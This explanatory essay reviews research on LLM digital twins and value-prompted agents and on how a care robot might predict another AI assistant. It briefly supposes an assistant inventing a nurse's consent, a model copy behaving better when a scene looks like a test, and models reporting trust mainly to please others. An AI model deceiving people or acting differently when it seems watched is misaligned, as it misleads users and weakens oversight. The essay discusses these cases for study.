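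Additional information about a person isn't always relevant to the judgment being predicted. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that covering many topics isn't enough to produce a faithful twin, and proposes specifying which of a person's answers should count towards which prediction. The daughter's views on taxes, for example, probably don't help much in predicting whether she thinks relatives may hand out tablets. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) treats as an open question how well a twin can predict reactions to things the interview didn't cover. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* notes that the usual tests don't establish how many questions to real people a twin can replace.

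The answer probably depends on the use. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends deciding what evidence a use requires before testing the twin. It lists differences between people, cognitive biases and changes over time among the riskier things to simulate. By that standard, good results on a general survey wouldn't justify letting a robot decide on the daughter's behalf what she would think right. The robot could ask her about a few cases close to the ones it expects, such as a patient in pain while the nurse is away, and check its predictions against her answers. It would have to keep checking, because these tests cover one answer at a time, and a model that answers a single question as she would may not keep to her values through a long conversation.

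## Do simulated people keep the values they are given?

Suppose the designers of the care robot want to know how families would react if it told the nurse whenever a visitor opened the medicine cupboard. They could describe several hundred patients, relatives and nurses, have a language model play each one, and let them argue about it. They would learn something about real families only if an agent given the values of a loyal daughter argues like one, and still does so several conversations later.

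In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested about 1,200 agents to see whether they showed their assigned values at all, and whether those that did later lost them.

### From survey answers to a conversation

Each agent's profile came from a real participant in the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, politics and well-being. The simulation had five steps:

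1. **Profile.** Use the participant's answers to ten questions to place them as high, medium or low on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular-rational ones, such as science and autonomy. The other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance and creativity.
2. **Prompt.** Write a 100-word biography from facts such as age, country, job and religion. Add the two value positions and a randomly chosen way of arguing, such as persuasive or receptive.
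3. **Interaction.** Pair the agent with one from another culture to discuss a claim, such as that farmers in dry regions need limits on water. Before each reply, the agent guesses the other's values and decides whether to adapt, hold its position or reject the other's argument.
4. **Memory.** Summarise each conversation and add the summary to the agent's later prompts.
5. **Scoring.** Have another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read what the agent said and rate its values on two five-point scales, for the first two conversations and for the whole history.

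The average agent had about six conversations.

### Most agents failed at the start

For example, an agent with a traditional profile is faithful under the strict standard if the judge rates it as leaning traditional or strongly traditional. Under the lenient standard, a rating of "balanced" also passes.

| Model playing the agents | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) | Drifted later (lenient) |
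|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Fewer than half the agents met the strict standard at the start, and few changed afterwards. This low drift isn't reassuring, because an agent that shows the wrong values throughout counts as stable.

Agents with moderate values had the most trouble keeping their assigned values. In the shares that follow, 19.8% of the original profiles were balanced on both scales. By the end, the judge rated only 13.0% of the GPT-4o agents as balanced on both, and about 7% of the agents played by each of the other two models. The share of agents that were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10.3% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and to nearly 40% for the other two models.

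The topics may explain part of this shift, since they included unemployment benefits, crop prices and the retirement age, which are hard to discuss without mentioning economic security. A real person with moderate values might sound just as worried about money. Atif and colleagues compared the agents with the participants' survey answers, not with what the participants would say about these topics, so we can't tell how many real people would have passed the test.

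The biographies seem to have made the agents less faithful to their assigned values. When the researchers removed personal details and left only the values, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. This test used just 82 agents, chosen to cover the different combinations of values, so some of the improvement may come from a different mix of profiles. But the result fits the stereotyping that Zewail and colleagues found. If a prompt gives secular values to a village grandmother who sounds devout, the model may follow her biography rather than those values.

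Telling an agent to be persuasive multiplied its odds of failing by three to five. Atif and colleagues suspect that the instruction makes a model argue for whatever sounds convincing and acceptable. If so, a simulated daughter who has to persuade the nurse would be worse evidence of the real daughter's values than one who only has to explain herself.

### How much depends on the judge

To choose a judge, the researchers had two people rate 40 of the conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.41 with the human raters, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.10. Gemini also agreed much more with one rater (0.67) than with the other (0.35). The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, and Atif and colleagues present them as approximate.

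The figures for drift have two further problems. The judge rated the first two conversations and the whole history, which includes them, in a single response, so the two ratings were likely to be similar. The prompt also restated the agent's values at every turn and described values as deeply ingrained and slow to change. Agents that received their values only at the beginning might drift much more. Neither problem affects the finding that many agents failed at the start, so that finding is more secure.

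### One strong value at a time

Language models do better with a simpler task. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, tend to conflict. The researchers told seven openly available models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of the ten, and included a short description of that value. They then gave the models questionnaires about values, personality and behaviour, repeating each prompt 100 times.

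They wanted to know whether values and behaviour are related in the same way as in people. Among people, for example, a value may go with giving to some charities and not to others. The researchers calculated the correlation between every value and every behaviour in the simulated population, took the same correlations from studies of people, and compared the two sets:

similarity = correlation between (value–behaviour links in people) and (value–behaviour links in the model)

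| What the questions covered | Average similarity across seven models |
|---|---|
| Choices between own gain and charity | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Which causes to donate to | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

A simulated population also needs people without a dominant value, who may make up as much as 53% of a real population. The best method the researchers tried was to represent these people with the answers the model gave without a value prompt.

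These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than it looks. The value descriptions and several of the questionnaires come from the same theory, so a model could often pick the expected answer by matching words. Most of the questions also ask what someone would do or usually does, so they don't test whether the simulated person actually acts that way. And an AI system is more likely to have a person's answers to some questions than a tidy description of their most important value. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a completed values questionnaire, the average similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.42, although GPT-OSS-120B did equally well with both.

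Assigned values face a harder test when the situation offers other reasons to act. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents a value such as tradition or frugality and had them shop and book travel on copies of real websites. The values influenced the agents' choices. For instance, agents acting for someone who valued tradition looked for family-owned cafés. But badges for discounts and bestsellers often overrode the assigned value. With badges on the page, GPT-4o finished in an average of 2.6 steps instead of 5.9, so it compared fewer options. The agents sometimes still justified these choices by citing the assigned value, so a designer can't tell from an agent's explanation alone whether that value affected its choice.

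### Paying to punish unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared agents directly with the people they copied. In the study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults watched one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15 to 15 up to 20 to 10. Each participant had 10 points and could spend some of them, between 0 and 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. They played 60 rounds each, one for every combination of split and cost.

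The researchers then simulated each participant with four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), which made 4,068 agents in all. Each prompt included the person's age, gender and scores on five psychological scales, including one that measures how strongly they react to injustice done to others.

In some ways the agents resembled people. When a split was more unfair, they reported more negative emotions, and more negative emotions went with more punishment. All the agents except GPT-3.5 also reported feeling better after punishing an unfair split than after accepting one. Having to report emotions made both people and agents punish more, so a designer who first asks a simulated visitor how they feel may change the visitor's answer about what they will do.

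But people punished more as the split became more unfair, while the agents mostly switched from accepting to punishing as soon as the split was 16 to 14. Worse splits made little difference after that. The agents also punished much more often overall. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people.

Cost also affected the agents' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it was more expensive. People punished less as the cost rose, even though all 10 of their points were worth only a tenth of a yuan. When punishing was expensive, emotion had less influence on people's decisions but more on those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason before answering.

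Liu and colleagues also ran agents without profiles. These were less like people than the agents with profiles were, so the profiles reduced the differences but didn't remove them. The two reasoning models were closer to people than the other two, and newer models may be closer still.

Suppose a visitor sees a cousin take a tablet from the cupboard, and reporting it would ruin a family dinner. A simulated visitor with the same tendencies might report one tablet as readily as a whole box, and give too little weight to ruining the dinner. If the designers relied on such agents, they would expect relatives to enforce the household rule much more strictly than they do.

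### Training an agent on a moral preference

A designer can also change the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compares this with prompting. One of the games it uses is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Ordinary GPT-4o cooperated on the first move 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment. The researchers then told GPT-4o in the prompt either that it was purely self-interested or that it balanced self-interest with a moral principle. It cooperated often in both cases, and changing the payoffs had little systematic effect.

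For the fine-tuning, they wrote the moral preference as a utility function, a formula that scores each possible strategy:

utility = (1 − κ) × expected payoff against others as they are + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The second part expresses Kant's idea of acting only on rules you could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is 0 for a purely selfish agent, and the researchers set it to 0.5 for the moral one.

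Suppose both players get 65 if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. A player is equally likely to move first or second. The researchers assumed that 33% of others open with cooperation, 28% cooperate in response to cooperation, and 11% cooperate in response to defection. This gives:

| Strategy | Payoff against others as they are | Payoff if the other does the same | Utility with κ = 0.5 |
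|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 39.3 | 25 | 32.2 |
| Cooperate unless the other has just defected | 31.8 | 65 | 48.4 |

The selfish agent should therefore defect and the moral agent should cooperate. The researchers generated 400 examples for each type of agent, all from this one game with different payoffs. Each example included the reasoning and the best strategy.

After training, the moral agent cooperated on its first move 98% of the time and answered cooperation with cooperation 89% of the time. This last rate was only 32% in a version of the game where mutual cooperation paid so little that two players would earn more on average if the second one always defected. That is closer to the best choice under the function, so the agent wasn't simply repeating "cooperate".

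The researchers also estimated κ from the agents' choices. It was 0.05 for ordinary GPT-4o and 0.41 for the moral agent, not far from the intended 0.5. The selfish agent's estimated κ was 0.17 instead of the intended 0. This agent always cooperated on its first move, even though defecting would have been more profitable given its stated beliefs about the other player.

Fine-tuning clearly worked better than prompting, but the comparison was a little unfair because the prompts described the preferences only in general terms, while the training examples worked through the calculations. Lu and colleagues accept that a more detailed prompt might produce the desired behaviour, but they would regard that as writing the decision rules into the prompt.

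The trained agent follows a formula closely, but it may still be a poor model of a person. The same method gave an estimated κ of only 0.10 for people. To simulate the patient's daughter this way, the designers would first need to know her κ and whether this kind of formula fits her.

The agents also differed from people on driverless cars. People were less willing to buy a car that saves the most lives than one that protects its passengers, even though they tended to think that saving the most lives was right. The moral agent preferred the car that saves the most lives, and rated its willingness to buy one at about 66 out of 100 whether it was travelling with a relative or a coworker. But ordinary GPT-4o gave similar ratings, 66 and 71, so the training can't explain much of the moral agent's willingness.

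### What a persona leaves to the model

A persona can change an agent's judgements without removing the model's own tendencies. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had four models adopt personas and judge 131 relationship disputes from Reddit, chosen because people were evenly divided over whether to blame the narrator or the others involved. Each of the 500 personas combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Ideology and personality made the most difference. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the narrator most, and libertarian left-wing ones least.

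For three of the four models, however, every group of personas on average put more blame on the narrator than on the others. With the fourth, Qwen3, the personas more often blamed the others. A designer who used only one of these models could easily mistake its bias for a fact about people.

The agent's role in the story also mattered. On a scale where 1 means the narrator is to blame and 5 means the others are, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an onlooker, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. Changing the role could reverse whom GPT-4o blamed, while changing the persona affected how much it blamed the narrator. To predict what the daughter will think of the visitor, the designers should therefore decide whether she is hearing about the quarrel or is part of it.

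When personas with opposing views debated a dispute, those with open and agreeable personalities reached agreement more often. This pattern and several others match findings from psychology. But a model that had learned only stereotypes about conservatives or agreeable people could produce the same patterns, and the study did not compare the personas with real people who had the same combinations of traits.

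A simulation can also reach the same result as people in a different way. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), 800 agents played a game that 764 people had already played. Players choose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food also have a higher risk of a predator attack. They play alone first, then in pairs. Each pair ends up halfway between the two players' choices, and both players share the outcome. The agents' personas described only an attitude to risk, and the agents followed it. When playing alone, cautious agents chose place 3.1 on average and bold agents chose 7.2.

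In pairs, both people and agents moved towards their partner's choice. The bolder partner conceded more among people, but the more cautious partner did among agents. People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them, but the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. The personas didn't mention returning a concession, so this behaviour probably came from the model's own defaults. All the agents used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and other models may behave differently.

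If the designers simulated an argument between the daughter and the nurse, they might correctly predict that the two would compromise. They could still be wrong about whether the daughter would soften if the nurse gave way first.

### Checks against real people

Even an inaccurate simulation can help designers find objections they hadn't thought of, because designers can judge each objection on its merits. But to estimate how many families would object, or what would change their minds, they need evidence that the agents respond as real people do.

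Without collecting new human data, the designers can run the same scene without personas, then again with the values swapped between characters. If the simulated daughter objects just as often with the nurse's values, the objection comes from the model or the scene rather than from her values. The designers should also ask a few people who haven't seen the profiles to read some of the conversations and say which values each character shows. If these readers can't agree, a model's score for faithfulness means little.

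The most useful check is to give a small group of real relatives the same scene in several versions. The visitor might take one tablet or the whole box, reporting it might cause no trouble or start a family quarrel, and the nurse might or might not make the first concession. The designers can then compare how the relatives' answers and the agents' answers change between versions. Average answers alone wouldn't reveal that an agent ignores the consequences of reporting. The group should include people without strong views, since simulated moderates were the least likely to keep their views.

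The value prompts reproduced people's choices between their own gain and charity fairly well, but were only half as good for helping and sharing. What happens at the cupboard is closer to helping and sharing, so the scenes have to be about medicine and families.

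## What changes when the other agent is an AI system?

Suppose the patient's daughter is too busy to visit and has an AI assistant deal with the household for her. The assistant asks the care robot for a list of the patient's medicines and adds that the nurse has agreed. The robot has to judge whether the assistant might have made up the nurse's consent, and what the assistant will do with the list. It would need to know the same things about a human visitor, but it has different evidence when dealing with an AI.

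### Published rules

Some AI companies publish rules for their models, whereas human visitors don't publish the rules they live by. OpenAI released the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec is built around five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people in making their own choices, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and is unsure of, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

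If the assistant runs on an OpenAI model, these values make it less likely to have invented the nurse's consent. They help less in predicting what it will do with the list. Confidentiality is a professional norm, but the daughter may want the list sent to her brother, and faithfulness to her intent is one of the five values too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases, which are the ones where a modeller needs the most help.

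Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, acknowledges that a model's behaviour may depart from it. Anthropic describes such departures in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Some of its specialised models also don't fully fit the constitution. The robot therefore needs to know which Claude model it is dealing with.

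These documents describe what a company wants from its models, so they are good evidence of a model's conduct only if the training worked. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. With *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI released some early results on how well its models followed an older version of the Spec, but such results go out of date when the company replaces the model or the rules. A comment under *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* adds that a company could use a more powerful model internally, for research or lobbying, under rules that outsiders have never seen.

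Published rules also make a fully informed judgement easier, because the robot can load the assistant's rules instead of inferring them. That judgement would show whether the assistant follows the Spec, but not whether the Spec is good.

### Instructions from several people

The Spec lets developers direct the model in their applications within boundaries OpenAI sets, and lets users direct its work within the limits that remain, so the same model can behave differently in two apps. One developer might tell it to finish every errand without delay, and another to get written consent before it handles medical records. If the robot could read these instructions, it would know exactly what others had told the agent to do, which it can rarely know about a person. But a developer may have no reason to show them to somebody else's robot.

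If the assistant keeps pressing for the list, the cause might be the model's training or instructions from the developer or the daughter. The robot can try to separate these by comparing assistants. If another family's assistant uses the same app and presses just as hard, the daughter's instructions are probably not the cause. If an assistant in a different app runs on the same model and doesn't press, the model's training probably isn't the cause either.

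A delegate can also be more honest than the person it acts for. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies procedures that assign people to places, such as pupils to schools, based on the preferences they report. Some of these procedures give people no reason to lie about their preferences, but people often lie anyway. In comparable settings, language models were much more likely than people to truthfully report the preferences they were acting on.

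Incentives don't fully explain this. One procedure that never rewards lying didn't always produce more honesty than another that sometimes can reward it. A robot that distrusted the assistant as much as it would distrust a pushy relative might therefore be too suspicious, at least in tasks like these.

### Code and copies

Knowing how another agent works can make it much easier to predict. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the exact rules of some simple game-playing programs. For 52 of 54 moves, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the program's next action to within 0.001.

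A language model is much harder to read. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can look through them and find a rule for how it handles consent. Researchers can find directions inside a model that correspond to care or loyalty, as Yu and colleagues did, but they can't tell from these how the model will weigh loyalty to the daughter against the nurse's rule.

Copies of the assistant's model are probably more useful. The robot's makers could run the model with thousands of invented families and count how often it falsely claims that someone consented. They couldn't do this with a human visitor, who would remember the earlier trials. Winfield's robots could simulate each other because they were built alike, and a robot that runs on the same language model as the assistant can use its own model to simulate the assistant in a similar way. However, a copy predicts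 the assistant's behavior well only if it has the same instructions and information. It may also behave better if the scene looks like a test, as a visitor might in front of a camera.

Even unlimited trials wouldn't settle what the assistant values, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows what an agent would do in every situation. Testing copies brings a modeller closer to that knowledge, so it helps more with predicting an AI system than with judging its motives.

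An agent can predict its own copy fairly well by working out what it would do itself, because a copy with the same instructions, facing the same choice, will probably use the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues' moral agent considered what it would get if the other player used its strategy. That assumption is only hypothetical with most opponents, but it is probably true of a copy. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

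### An agent that changes between meetings

An AI system's values can change more abruptly than a person's. A company can replace the model behind the assistant overnight, and the developer can rewrite its instructions, while its name and manner stay the same. A trust score like the stock traders' would then describe the assistant as it was before the change.

Suppose an assistant has sent a robot a hundred honest messages, and the robot finds that the next one is false. Suppose also that a reliable assistant sends a false message 1% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. If the robot thought there was a 0.1% chance that the assistant had become careless, the false message raises this to about 5%. If the robot knew about a recent update and put the chance at 10%, the same message raises it to 85%. The robot should record which model and instructions it dealt with, when it can find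 these out, and rely less on the old record when either changes.

An agent's behaviour can also change with the language of the conversation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play repeated games in English and Vietnamese. They used software trained to recognise standard strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move, to classify the models' moves. The strategies differed between models and between languages, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the model. These models are old, but the result is a reason to test the assistant in the language the family uses.

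### Why a model of people misleads

A robot with little evidence about the assistant might treat it as a person. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in rock-paper-scissors. It used an earlier experiment in which 411 people played 300 rounds against simple bots, each with a pattern that players could discover and exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B then played under nearly the same conditions, with 20 games against each of the 15 bots.

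The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the bots with fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually won at a similar rate. GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the games went on. Neither the people nor the models did well against the most complex of these bots.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI system write short programs that predicted each player's moves, and chose the simplest ones that predicted well. All the programs learned which moves paid off and tried to predict the opponent, but they kept different records of the opponent's moves:

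| Player | Record of the opponent's moves | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-OSS-120B | How often each move comes up | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move comes up after each previous move | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | A still finer breakdown | 27 |

Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper, scissors in rotation. Each move comes up a third of the time, so a player who only counts each move, which takes three numbers, sees no pattern. A player who counts how often each move follows each other move, which takes nine, can see that paper follows rock and play scissors. People can still beat such an opponent, because their program also learned which of its own moves had worked after each combination of moves.

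The program fitted to people predicted the language models less well than the programs fitted to those models did, and the models' programs were worse at predicting people. Each of the programs fitted to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models predicted the other two models almost as well as its own. A modeller facing an unfamiliar AI system may therefore do better starting from a similar AI system than from a person, though GPT-OSS-120B shows that not all language models are alike. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players think, and the human program describes an average person rather than an expert.

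Rock-paper-scissors involves no promises or sharing. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) compares people and language models in a wider range of games, using 15 earlier studies. The models usually split money more equally than people, cooperated more, or played closer to the textbook solution. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

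Teo proposes that people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, while language models reproduce it from their training. This may explain some of the results, but not those from the games about sharing and cooperation. The textbook solution to a one-off prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so a model that reproduced it would cooperate less than people do, but the models cooperated more. A robot that treats the assistant as a person could therefore underestimate both how generous it is and how quickly it will spot a pattern in the robot's replies.

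### Playing well without knowing the opponent

The other AI system may also use a language model to predict the assistant. Wang and colleagues inferred how models represent opponents from the models' moves, but Xie and colleagues measured these representations more directly with a game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point from the hider if the actions match and loses one to the hider if they don't. Some of the opponents were programs that form beliefs about what the other player will do. The researchers could look up these beliefs and the exact probability of each program's next action, which nobody can do with a person.

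A seeker can choose well and still be badly wrong about the opponent. Suppose the opponent has a 55% chance of going left. A seeker who thinks the chance is 95% makes the same correct choice as one who thinks it is 55%. The mistake would matter if the seeker had to decide how much to bet.

Training produced this kind of improvement in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, the untrained model lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker, while the trained one gained 2.3. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version, which also learned to write out its reasoning about the opponent, improved in both roles too. But its predictions of the opponent's actions had an average squared error of 0.131, higher than the 0.052 it would have got by always answering 50%.

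GPT-5.4 had a related difficulty. It could use correct information about an opponent much better than it could work that information out from the opponent's moves. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimates of the opponent's beliefs, and in 52 when the researchers gave it the true beliefs. In a separate test, its estimates of these beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%.

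The tests were small, the game had only two actions, and a simple rule could turn the true beliefs into good choices. But the tests suggest that the robot should ask the nurse whether she agreed, rather than try to work it out from the assistant's messages. They also suggest that a good record is weak evidence that the robot understands the assistant, because a robot that refuses every request for the list will never leak it, even if it is wrong about the assistant.

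### Trust between language models

The robot could also ask the assistant about its attitudes, such as whether it trusts the robot. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested whether such answers match behaviour. They paired each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) with another instance of itself. They then tried to make one instance trust the other through a short friendly conversation, a pre-written script of such a conversation, or a prompt that described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration.

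They then measured trust in three ways. The model answered a questionnaire designed for people in close relationships. It decided how much of a budget, from $10 to $100,000, to invest with the other agent. Finally, the other agent argued against the model's usual answer to a contentious question, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer.

Every way of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. But the measures of trust were either hardly related or strongly opposed. For instance, a friendly conversation combined with a trusting prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Buyl and colleagues suspect that models report trust mainly to please the other party. A questionnaire written for couples may also be a poor test for software. Either way, the robot shouldn't rely on what the assistant says about trust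 to predict its behavior.

Telling a model only that it was talking to another AI had much less effect than describing a particular relationship. So the robot shouldn't expect the assistant to trust it more just because both are AI systems.

The result about persuasion also applies to the robot. If the assistant chats pleasantly for a while before asking for the list, the robot's language model may become easier to persuade, even though the reasons for handing over the list are no better. As a precaution, a copy of the model that hasn't seen the chat could judge the request.

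### Do people expect the same of an AI delegate?

The robot also has to predict how the family and the nurse will judge what the assistant does. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about decisions that a language model makes on someone's behalf. Participants rated each decision on a four-point scale, converted to scores from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). They could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what participants think others find appropriate.

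In the first experiment, someone divides £10 with a person who has no say. In the second, an ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The table shows how much the average rating changed when a language model took a person's place.

| Other player's share, out of 10 | Model makes the split | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
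|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 7 | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

The equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a model made it, so people applied the same standard to both. But they rated the model's decision lower for every split that gave the other player £7 or less, including the equal one. The differences are small relative to the scale, whose neighbouring points are 0.67 apart.

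People didn't clearly object when a model rejected an offer on someone's behalf. They also found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but the difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more. This is odd if people reject offers to punish unfairness, because these offers favour the person who rejects them. People may be suspicious of generous offers from a machine, or care less about its offers.

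The experiments don't show whether people object to the machine or to the person who left the decision to it. A comparison with a human delegate, such as a lawyer or a friend who divides the money for someone, would have helped separate the two objections. If people dislike delegation itself, the daughter might have annoyed the nurse just as much by sending a secretary.

People also behave differently towards AI systems. Hoshino and colleagues describe a study by Dvorak and others in which 3,552 people played classic economic games. Those who knew they were playing with a language model showed less trust, fairness and cooperation than those who played with a person. In another study, which Teo cites, players expected language models to think further ahead than human players. So a robot that has seen how the nurse treats the daughter can't assume that the nurse will treat the daughter's assistant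 the same way.

### Does the assistant have values?

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that AI agents can have values, contrary to the view that technology is neutral and only the people who make or use it have values. On their account, a value ranks a person's options and motivates their choice. For example, an honest customer who could easily steal a book they can't afford prefers to leave the shop without it. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent can have values in this sense, because it chooses between options and designers can build a moral ranking of those options into it. Swoboda and Lauwaert cite experiments with text-based games in which agents with an "artificial conscience" or ethical prompts behaved more ethically than agents without them.

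These experiments show that design can change an agent's conduct. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the agent has values. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defends the neutrality of technology, defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs. A sceptic can use this definition to argue that ranking options isn't enough, since a chess program ranks moves without endorsing any. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "having a value" requires, and more observations of the assistant may not resolve it.

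It is possible to predict what a language model will do without settling whether it has genuine intentions. Huynh and colleagues deny that language models have them, and attribute the models' behaviour to patterns from training and to the situation. They still use "behavioural intention" to mean a rule that leads from past moves to the next one, and they infer such rules from how the models play. Someone who believed that the models had genuine intentions could use the same method and make the same predictions.

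To predict whether the assistant will invent someone's consent, the robot needs to know in which situations the assistant is honest. The assistant might be honest in ordinary conversations but lie when the daughter is in a hurry or when nobody could find out. The robot's makers can test a copy of the assistant under pressure without settling the dispute over whether its honesty is real. We expect real values to hold up under pressure, but they would need the test even if the honesty were real, because people with real values also give in to temptation.

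The dispute matters more for blame, which depends on whether an agent acted intentionally and for what reasons. If the nurse never agreed, the robot can report that the message was false and stop relying on the assistant, without claiming that the assistant deserves blame. The nurse can still blame the daughter if she told the assistant to say whatever would get the list, or complain to the developer if the app's instructions were at fault.
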